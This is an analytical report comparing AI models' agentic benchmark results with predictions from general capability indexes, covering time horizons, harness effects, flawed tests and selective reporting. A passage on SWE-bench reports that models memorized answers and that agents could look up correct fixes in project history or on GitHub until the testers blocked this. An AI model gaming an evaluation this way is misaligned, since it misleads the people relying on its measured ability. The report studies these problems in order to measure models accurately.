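All four Claude models in the table did better than predicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon was just over a third of its predicted value. Only Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have large residuals. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, about one doubling either way, so a residual of 0.5 in one model could easily be noise.

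The fit across all nine models has an R² of 0.45, compared with 0.92 for the relationship behind Epoch's forecasts, probably because these nine are much closer together in general ability.

With only nine models, a single one can change the fitted line. The line through all nine rises by one doubling of time horizon for every 5.0 ECI points, which happens to match Epoch's rule of thumb. Without Opus 4.5, each doubling takes 8.6 points, and GPT-5 moves from 0.2 doublings below the line to 0.2 above. The other three Claude models stay above the line either way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stays far below. Still, it is not settled whether Claude models do better or worse than predicted, since one forecast from early 2026 assumed that Anthropic's models fall short of their predicted time horizons and OpenAI's exceed them.

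Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, had a time horizon of 870 minutes (14.5 hours). akimakimov found that this was 1.95 times as long as the exponential trend in time horizons predicted, or 1.43 standard deviations above the trend, which is not very unusual. The trend is based on release dates, not general scores, so this comparison can't show whether Opus 4.6 was better at agentic work or better at everything. GPT-5.2 is a more useful comparison. On Epoch's revised figures, Opus 4.6 has an ECI 1 point lower than GPT-5.2, yet its time horizon was 2.2 times as long. METR's correction in March reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 12 hours, but GPT-5.2's may have fallen too, in which case the ratio would have changed little.

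### A prediction from Claude models alone

Alexander Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR and Epoch, made a similar forecast using only Anthropic's models. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks, and publishes it as a chart in its system cards (the documents that accompany new models). In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry read the values off the chart and fitted a line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% time horizon.

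This close fit within one family doesn't show that Claude models are typical of models in general. If every Claude model had twice the time horizon of other models with the same general score, a line fitted only to Claude models would include that difference and fit just as well. The fit suggests that Claude's departure, whatever its size, has been fairly steady from one model to the next. A high R² is also easier to get from a few models than from many, and Anthropic's internal benchmarks may resemble METR's tasks more closely than public ones do.

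Barry's forecasts have not yet had a fair test. He predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours. METR then tested an early version of the model. Its 50% time horizon was above 16 hours, which is too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably, and its 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 0.8 doublings below the forecast.

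In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Barry pointed out that Anthropic's index value was for the April 7 version, which was later than the one METR had tested. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. By then Anthropic had also recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which alone lowered the 80% forecast to 4.6 hours. With that forecast, the miss would be under 0.6 doublings. Barry also predicted 50% time horizons of 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7, down from 18.8, and 20 hours for Opus 4.8. METR listed Opus 4.7 among the models for which it had not published a time horizon.

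### Comparing a general index with an agentic index

For models from late 2026, the gap between a model's general and agentic scores is only a rough guide to how far it departs from the prediction, even when both scores come from the same testing firm, because the two indexes use different tests. Artificial Analysis publishes a general index, an index for coding agents and about a dozen others, each with its own set of tests. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 61 on the firm's general index and 51 on its agentic index. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 61 and 58.

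Astra scored 7 points lower than Sol on the agentic index, although the two models had the same general score. Comparing models at the same general level is more informative than subtracting each model's agentic score from its general score, which gives a shortfall of 10 points for Astra and 3 for Sol. The two indexes aren't on a common scale, so a 58 on one can't be compared directly with a 61 on the other. If the agentic tests are harder, almost every model will score lower on them, including models that are unusually good agents.

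Astra's result fits its profile on Epoch's index, where its software-engineering ECI was 2 points below its general ECI. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, departs in the same direction, since it improved on the general index but not on the coding-agent index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on both the general and the agentic index, but this alone doesn't show that Fable is an unusually good agent, because a model with a higher general score ought to have a higher agentic score too.

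Most models don't have a partner with exactly the same general score, so the usual method is to fit a line through all models and measure each one's distance from it. One weak model can distort these distances badly. Suppose five strong models score 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64 on a general index, and each scores exactly 5 points lower on an agentic one. All five lie on a straight line. Adding a weak model that scores 30 on the general index and 10 on the agentic one, 15 points below that line, makes the best-fitting line steeper. The weakest of the five strong models is now 2.0 points above prediction and the strongest is 1.8 points below, although their scores haven't changed.

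The weak model is only 0.6 points from the new line, so readers could not tell from a list of residuals that it caused the problem. A comparison among frontier models should use a line fitted only to them, or at least include a check of how the residuals change when each model is left out.

### Chinese open-weight models in US government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models, on both agentic tasks and science and mathematics questions. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 was behind the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

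Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on GPQA (83.8% to 78.8%) and on OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test (84.3% to 66.7%), but lower on SWE-bench Verified (56.2% to 66.7%) and on CVE-Bench, an agentic cybersecurity test (50.5% to 66.7%). If a single general ability determined both models' scores, differences in the benchmarks' difficulty or slope could change the size of the gap between the models but not which one scored higher. So unless the reversal is noise, at least one of the two models departs from a single general scale.

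We can't tell from this comparison which of the two models is unusual, and Opus 4 comes from the family with a reputation for good software engineering and weak mathematics. Kimi's results are less lopsided against GPT-5, which it trailed by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on OTIS-AIME. The gap was clearly larger only in cybersecurity, at 15 points on CVE-Bench and 33.5 on Cybench, a second agentic test.

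In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found a similar profile in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, at 90% to 91%, and slightly ahead on three mathematics tests. It trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of cybersecurity challenges, though CAISI estimated its score from only part of the test. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%.

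DeepSeek V4 Pro did equally badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that don't involve software or tools, scoring 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are both non-public. On SWE-bench Verified, which is agentic but public, DeepSeek was only 5 points behind. The pattern may therefore have as much to do with the tests being unfamiliar as with their being agentic. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would mainly raise scores on public tests.

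On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, which CAISI fixed before seeing the results, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes standard errors, which help separate real differences from noise. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

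| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (agentic, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench (agentic, non-public) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
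| CTF-Archive-Diamond (agentic, public) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |

Compared with Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 does worse on every agentic test than its science scores suggest. The two models are level on GPQA Diamond and not clearly different on FrontierScience, but Opus leads by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified (4.7 standard errors), 19 on PortBench (3.2 standard errors) and 9 on the cybersecurity challenges (2.2 standard errors). On ExploitBench, another agentic cybersecurity test, Opus scored 38% and GLM 21%.

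GLM lags GPT-5.5 less on SWE-bench Verified than on GPQA Diamond, but more on PortBench and the cybersecurity challenges. Percentage points understate differences near the top of a scale, so it is fairer to compare the odds of success, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. GPT-5.5's odds are 2.0 times GLM's on GPQA Diamond, 1.4 times on SWE-bench Verified, 5.0 times on PortBench and 3.7 times on the cybersecurity challenges. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern, with ratios of 2.3, 1.5, 4.5 and 5.1 in the same order. The odds are only a rough guide for the two software tests, because CAISI scores them by the share of test cases passed and not by whole tasks.

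Measured in months, GLM-5.2 is no further behind the leading models on agentic work than it is overall. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It judged its cybersecurity capability, using only agentic tests, similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A lag in months depends on how fast the leading models have been improving in each field, so it can be short even where the gap in scores is wide.

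*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes ran no science or mathematics tests, so their results can't show whether Kimi K3 is a weak agent for its general level or simply a weaker model.

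CAISI's table also gives mixed evidence on whether Claude overperforms on agentic tests of software engineering. Opus 4.8 scored below GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but beat it by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which makes Claude look like an overperformer. It doesn't look like one on PortBench, where it lost by 17 points. The differences on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are both more than twice their standard error.

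## How much of a departure comes from the way it is measured?

Changing the predictor, the tasks or the harness can change a model's measured departure by half a doubling of time horizon or 10 points on a benchmark, as much as most reported departures. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank by almost half when METR revised its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's shortfall of 1.4 doublings is harder to explain by measurement choices.

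### Predictors that contain agentic tests

Epoch's December 2025 forecast for Opus 4.5 was too low, but another forecaster who rebuilt the index in February 2026 did not find the same underestimate for Claude. The new version's ten benchmarks were all agentic or hard reasoning tests, and included the newly added SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GDPval-AA (agentic office work) and ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster then fitted METR's time horizons to the index for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the more capable ones. The fit was very close for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. If anything, Claude models fell slightly below their predicted time horizons, while several OpenAI models exceeded theirs. Gemini 3 Pro's 18.5% shortfall comes from the same fit.

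The residual is smaller when the predictor includes agentic tests, as the Artificial Analysis index does. If those tests carry three quarters of the weight, a model that scores 4 points higher on them than on the other tests has a residual of only 1 point.

The rebuilt index had only three scores for GPT-5.3 Codex, one of the two new models in the forecast, and all three came from agentic tests. Any general advantage at agentic work would disappear from the model's residual, which could reflect only whether METR's tasks suited it better than other agentic tests did. Three of the four scores for Opus 4.6, the other new model, were also agentic. The ordinary ECI has a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, among them SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode and APEX-Agents, so the estimate of Claude's advantage in software engineering, about 3 ECI points, is probably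 too low.

Shrinkage can't turn a positive residual into a negative one, however. Claude models may have done relatively better on the ten chosen benchmarks than on METR's tasks, or the slight shortfall may be noise. The forecaster also fitted the line to the same eight models being judged against it, which pulls all their residuals towards zero.

The rebuilt index was also unstable. It first put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because Opus had scored very well on ARC-AGI-2, which had the highest estimated difficulty of any benchmark in the fit. Google soon released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and when the forecaster added them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. Codex had a SWE-bench Pro score and Opus didn't, so Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model's own scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the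 lead with a forecast of 11 hours.

### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR released a new version of its time horizons, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
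| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |

Both OpenAI models gained more than any of the Claude models. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5, which had almost the same general ECI, fell from 1.07 doublings on the old tasks to 0.58 on the new ones.

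METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. A smaller part came from moving to a new evaluation platform, which also changed the harness. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 on the new one. On the new tasks, it was almost the same on both platforms, at 116 and 119 minutes.

The new 95% intervals still overlap substantially, at 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 117 to 480 for GPT-5. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of these intervals, a METR researcher argued that differences between models are more certain than the overlap suggests. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and every model faces the same tasks. This is a good argument if an easier set of tasks helps all models equally. But the January revision moved GPT-5's estimate four times as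 far as Opus 4.5's, so at least some of the uncertainty about tasks probably applies to the difference between models too.

Very few of the tasks are useful for measuring the strongest models. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so those tasks are almost no help in finding the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and has estimated the times for the rest. The METR researcher said that Opus 4.6's time horizon is beyond what the suite can measure accurately, so its large apparent lead over GPT-5.2 is less certain than it appears from the published numbers.

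### The harness

Changing the harness can affect a score more than switching from one leading model to another. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested 9 models on 9 agentic benchmarks in 21,730 runs, using more than one harness for some benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent, a harness designed for the benchmark, beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

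Both models lost 34 points, so Claude's lead was 22 points in either harness. A harness that is equally bad for every model lowers all the scores but doesn't make any model look unusual. A harness distorts residuals when it suits some models better than others. Kapoor and colleagues found an example in Online Mind2Web, a test of how well agents use websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which is built on browser-automation software, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

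*Harness-Bench* (2026) measured such effects by running ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 tasks. It removed the model's average and the harness's average from each score, leaving only what was specific to the pair. Kimi K3 did 7.0 points worse in Claude Code than the averages implied, and GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.6 points better in the Goose harness. Even these figures depend on which models are compared. GLM-5.3-Flash's 4.6 points fall to 1.9 when Qwen3.8 is excluded.

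### Separating the model from the harness

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated the contributions of model and harness separately. Their formula resembles the ECI's, but the model and the harness each have an ability, and the two add up:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)))

They fitted it to results on individual tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests whether a model can make software run faster. Different leaderboards rarely include the same pairing of model and harness, but they often share a model or a harness, so the fit can put all the results on one scale.

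Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest model ability (3.66), ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex (3.44) and Opus 4.6 (3.33). In the same harness, Gemini would succeed 58% of the time on a task that Opus 4.6 completes half the time. The two have the same general ECI, so by this measure Gemini is the better agent for its general level. Opus 4.6 did far better on MirrorCode, which points to the opposite conclusion. Opus 4.5 (2.61) was well ahead of GPT-5 (2.01), which supports the difference in their time horizons.

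The estimates of harness ability are less reliable, because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once in the data. Claude Code's estimate was surprisingly low at −0.71, compared with −0.49 for Terminus 2, a much plainer harness. Ge and colleagues point out that Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Terminus 2 and several other harnesses than in Claude Code. Claude's reputation as an agent therefore doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's own harness.

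The formula assumes that no model gets an extra benefit from a particular harness. It still predicted results for new pairings almost as well as a standard statistical model fitted to all the data, including those pairings. Any extra benefit was therefore probably small in these data, but Ge and colleagues warn that it may grow as developers train models alongside their own harnesses.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used a similar additive model across many benchmarks. The best and worst models differed by 45 percentage points, and the best and worst harnesses by 9. Model choice matters more overall, but 9 points is more than the gap between many pairs of leading models.

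### Does each model need its own harness?

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR checked whether its general-purpose harnesses put some models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, roughly what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's default harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the harness probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 had the longer time horizon.

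*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), found a much larger effect. CAIS ran both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, where a model can only type commands, and they scored 56.7% and 50.5%. Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Opus, and OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Opus therefore leads by 6 points in CAIS's results but trails by 4 in the companies' own. When CAIS switched from Terminus 2 to Codex, GPT-5.4 gained 4 points and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano gained 15.

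A common harness may favor one developer's models if it resembles the tools that developer used in training. Giving each model its own harness avoids that problem, but the result then depends partly on the quality of the developer's software. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends using a common harness to compare models, and the developers' products to find out what the best systems can do. A claim about the model itself needs results from a common harness, preferably from more than one.

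In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified and reran the most important models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the resulting improvement in scores as significant. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's setup, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, but it calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The rest of the gap must come from the harness, other settings or chance.

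Open-weight models have a further disadvantage because testers often run them through outside hosting companies. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut responses short or returned empty ones. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API and the standard one. A low agentic score for an open-weight model can therefore be partly the result of a technical fault.

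Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, is harder to correct for. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting didn't improve results in 21 of them. If a model's general and agentic scores come from different settings, we can't assume that the higher setting helped.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

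OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because many of the benchmark's tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked for features the task description never mentioned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the number of flawed tasks at about 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

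A model that wrote good fixes but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. A score of 97% leaves only 15 failures, so Opus 5 must have passed at least about 67 of the roughly 82 flawed tasks. It may be very good at guessing what the tests require, or it may remember the answers.

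Some models have certainly memorized some of the answers. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, all three reproduced details of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If all 31 successes came from memorization, they would account for 6 percentage points of its score.

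Memorization creates a misleading residual only if it helps some models more than others, and OpenAI didn't measure how much each model gained. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it on the non-public PortBench. This could be because Claude gained more from memorization, or because it is better at fixing bugs than at rewriting programs in another language.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, so the errors can raise scores as well as lower them. CAIS also found that agents could look up the correct fix in a project's version history or download it from GitHub, and had to block both routes.

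### Old tasks and fresh ones

A direct check for memorisation is to test models on bugs reported after the models were trained. SWE-rebench does this by collecting new tasks from code repositories. Wizwand lists its January 2026 results in *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and also lists SWE-bench Verified results for several of the same models, in more than one harness.

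| Model | SWE-bench Verified, in SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, in mini-SWE-agent | Fresh tasks | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | 37.9% | 33–35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 43.8% | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 41.3% | 29–33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 47.1% | 21–29 |

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lose the most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses the least. Opus loses as much as Kimi, which doesn't fit the idea that open-weight models are especially dependent on old public tests. The difference between Opus and Sonnet also doesn't suggest that Claude models in general owe their scores to memorization.

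The differences are too uncertain to support much more than that. The published percentages of tasks solved in five attempts are all multiples of 1/48, so there were evidently only 48 fresh tasks. The listed standard errors of 1 to 2 points seem to cover only variation between runs, but a different set of 48 tasks would typically move a score by 6 or 7 points.

The gaps are unstable from one month to the next. AI Productivity reports February scores of 65.3% for Opus 4.6 and 62.8% for GLM-5, a gap of 2.5 points, down from 10.8 in January. The same article treats it as a sign of contamination that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 0.2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 3 points apart on the fresh tasks. The February percentages imply a set of 57 tasks, on which 3 points is less than two tasks.

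The large drop that all four models share doesn't prove memorisation either, because the fresh tasks may just be harder. *ChainSWE* (2026) tested models on bugs from several collections, and the source of a task evidently matters at least as much as its age. In the most favourable setting, the models fixed an average of 57% of the bugs from the original SWE-bench. On two collections of newer tasks, they averaged 41% (SWE-bench Live) and 74% (SWE-rebench).

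### Selective reporting

Developers decide which results to publish, and this alone can make an ordinary model look like an unusually good agent. Suppose a developer runs a model on eight agentic benchmarks, and its scores match the predictions on average but vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer publishes only the four scores that are highest relative to the predictions, the model will appear to beat its predictions by about 6 points on average.

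It is hard to establish whether developers deliberately choose favourable benchmarks to report. When Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only benchmark in the rebuilt index for which both had published a score. Anthropic published an outstanding ARC-AGI-2 result for Opus but no SWE-bench Pro result. The forecaster suspected both companies of choosing favourable tests and lowered the time-horizon forecasts by hand, to 8.7 hours for Opus. METR's corrected figure was about 12 hours, so the adjustment for Opus seems to have been too large. Google published more results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including at least one weak agentic result.

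Even on the same benchmark, comparing developers' scores with independent ones can be misleading. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists two record scores as of September 2026. One is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, from standardised tests run by Scale AI, which made the benchmark. The other is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, from a collection of developers' own results. Much of the 28-point gap may come from the difference in testing. Developers' scores aren't always higher, though. CAIS measured a higher score for Opus 4.6 than Anthropic had reported.

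### How to judge a claimed departure

Anyone who reads that a model is a better or worse agent than its general scores predict can check the claim in five steps:

1. Compare the models in the same harness and at stated effort settings, and then in a second harness. A gap of 5 to 7 points in a single harness may be due to the pairing of model and harness.
2. Use fresh or non-public tasks, check that the tests accept correct solutions, and make sure the model can't look up the answers.
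3. Calculate an interval for the residual itself. It should include the uncertainty in the general score and the effect of drawing different tasks, as well as variation between runs.
4. Predict the result from tests that involve no agentic work, with a formula fitted only to other models of similar strength.
5. Repeat the comparison on a second agentic benchmark, chosen before anyone has seen the scores.

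## What do over- and underperforming models do differently during a task?

In a simulated bank, three Claude models did better than their general scores predicted at every stage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse at every stage. Other studies suggest that models often recognize the same problem but differ in what they do about it. Most of this evidence comes from AI annotators reading trajectories, so it is weaker than the evidence that agentic performance departs from what general scores predict.

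### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

A final score doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also scored what 15 models from eight families did during the banking tasks in tau2-Bench. These appear to be the 97 tasks described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). For example, a simulated customer reports a lost card, and the model has to find the bank's rules among about 700 documents. Some tools appear only in those documents, so a model that misses the right page can't carry out the request. Tasks need 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. The order can also matter, as when a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending.

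Each model attempted nearly every task once, producing 1,451 trajectories. Guo and colleagues used seven foundational scores, none of which involves agentic work, to predict how well the models would perform.

| Foundational ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Task understanding | MultiChallenge (conversations with several turns) |
| Information selection | MRCR (finding the right item in a very long text) |
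| Knowledge use | MMLU-Pro |
| Context integration | LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) |
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam |
| Self-monitoring | How well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones |
| Constrained expression | IFBench (following precise instructions) |

They then scored seven operations in the trajectories. For each task, an AI annotator first listed the goal, the constraints, the required actions and the acceptable end states. It then judged the trajectory against this list without seeing the model's name or the task's result. Each operation was scored 1 if it fully succeeded, 0.5 if it partly succeeded and 0 if it failed or was omitted, and the averages were rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

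| Operation | What the model has to do | Range across the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Keep to what the customer wants and is allowed | 63–81 |
| State tracking | Take in new information and tool results | 63–83 |
| Planning | Put the steps in a workable order | 65–84 |
| Action selection | Make the right call with the right details | 34–60 |
| Progress monitoring | Keep track of what is done, pending or blocked | 53–83 |
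| Recovery | Correct an earlier mistake and keep to the correction | 36–69 |
| Termination | Continue, stop or hand over at the right moment | 30–50 |

Even the best models often chose a wrong action or ended at the wrong point, although most kept track of what the customer wanted. But the seven scores overlap, so one bad decision can lower several at once. For example, the annotator judges goal interpretation from the model's later decisions.

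### The capability realization gap

Guo and colleagues predicted each model family's operation scores with a ridge regression fitted to the other seven families, so no Claude model, for example, affects the prediction for another Claude model. This is a stricter test than PACE's, which left out only one model at a time. Each fit had only 12 to 14 models for seven weights, so a few models could have pushed the weights to extremes. Ridge regression limits this by keeping the weights small. The capability realization gap is the residual, meaning a model's observed operation score minus its predicted one.

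| Model | Observed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.7 | 62.7 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.9 | 62.3 | +6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.8 | 66.5 | +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.7 | 64.2 | +5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5 | 63.4 | +5.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7 | 63.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.8 | 66.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1 | 68.3 | −3.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.9 | 54.4 | −4.5 |
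| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.0 | 61.7 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 68.5 | −13.7 |

The other four models were within 3 points of their predictions.

All three Claude models did better than predicted, but a model's developer doesn't fully explain the gap between its actual and predicted scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored almost exactly as predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell about 13 points short. Their foundational scores are within about 4 points of each other, except on self-monitoring, where Pro is 15 points ahead. The two DeepSeek models' gaps differ by 9 points. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 also did well, so Chinese open-weight models' shortfalls on coding and cybersecurity tests don't consistently carry over to the bank.

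An earlier pair of Gemini models shows a similar split. When Shi and colleagues supplied the necessary documents, Gemini 3 Pro completed 33% of the tasks, about as many as GPT-5.2. When the models had to find the documents from the command line, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 16%, while GPT-5.2 completed 26%. Much of Gemini 3 Pro's difficulty therefore came from finding the documents. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro in both settings.

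Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimated ability of eight models across 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, about 6 percentage points above Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate mixes general ability with agentic skill, because some of the benchmarks are question-answering tests, such as GPQA Diamond, that the researchers adapted so that models could use tools. Still, it suggests that something about the banking tasks suits this model badly.

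Gemini's shortfall in the bank is spread over all seven operations, from 10 points in state tracking to 17 in progress monitoring. Claude's advantage is more uneven. Its largest gaps are in recovery, at +21 for Fable 5, +20 for Opus 5 and +10 for Sonnet 5. Recovery is among the hardest operations to measure, so these gaps don't establish that Claude models owe their reputation to correcting their own mistakes. The annotator can score recovery only when a model has made a mistake and had a chance to fix it, and a model with a large recovery gap on some tasks doesn't reliably have one on others. The three models also have an advantage of between 3 and 9 points on each of the remaining operations.

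Models that followed instructions better, as measured by constrained-expression scores, tended to recover worse, with a correlation of −0.75. Opus 5 and Fable 5 have the two lowest constrained-expression scores and the two highest recovery scores. Without the Claude models, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be chance with only 12 models.

### How good are the predictions?

The foundational scores explain about 37% of the variation in overall operation scores, but much of that comes from one weak model. MiniMax M3 had very low scores for task understanding and information selection, and the regression correctly predicted that it would do badly. Without MiniMax's result, the share falls to about 13%. The rank correlation between predicted and observed scores is only 0.17, so the predictions are little help in judging which of two models will work better.

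The strength of the ridge penalty is also a problem. Guo and colleagues set it to 10 after trying different values on the same 15 models. When they instead chose it using only the training families, the average error rose from 4.5 points to 8.0, which is worse than the 5.9 from always guessing the training models' average. Any fixed penalty from 5 to 30 gives an error between 4.5 and 4.7, so the low error doesn't depend on choosing exactly 10. But nobody could have known that this was the right range without seeing the results.

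The main pattern doesn't depend on the regression, however. Compared with the plain average of the models outside their own family, the three Claude models scored 7 to 10 points higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10 points lower. These models did behave differently in the bank, but the exact size of each gap is doubtful.

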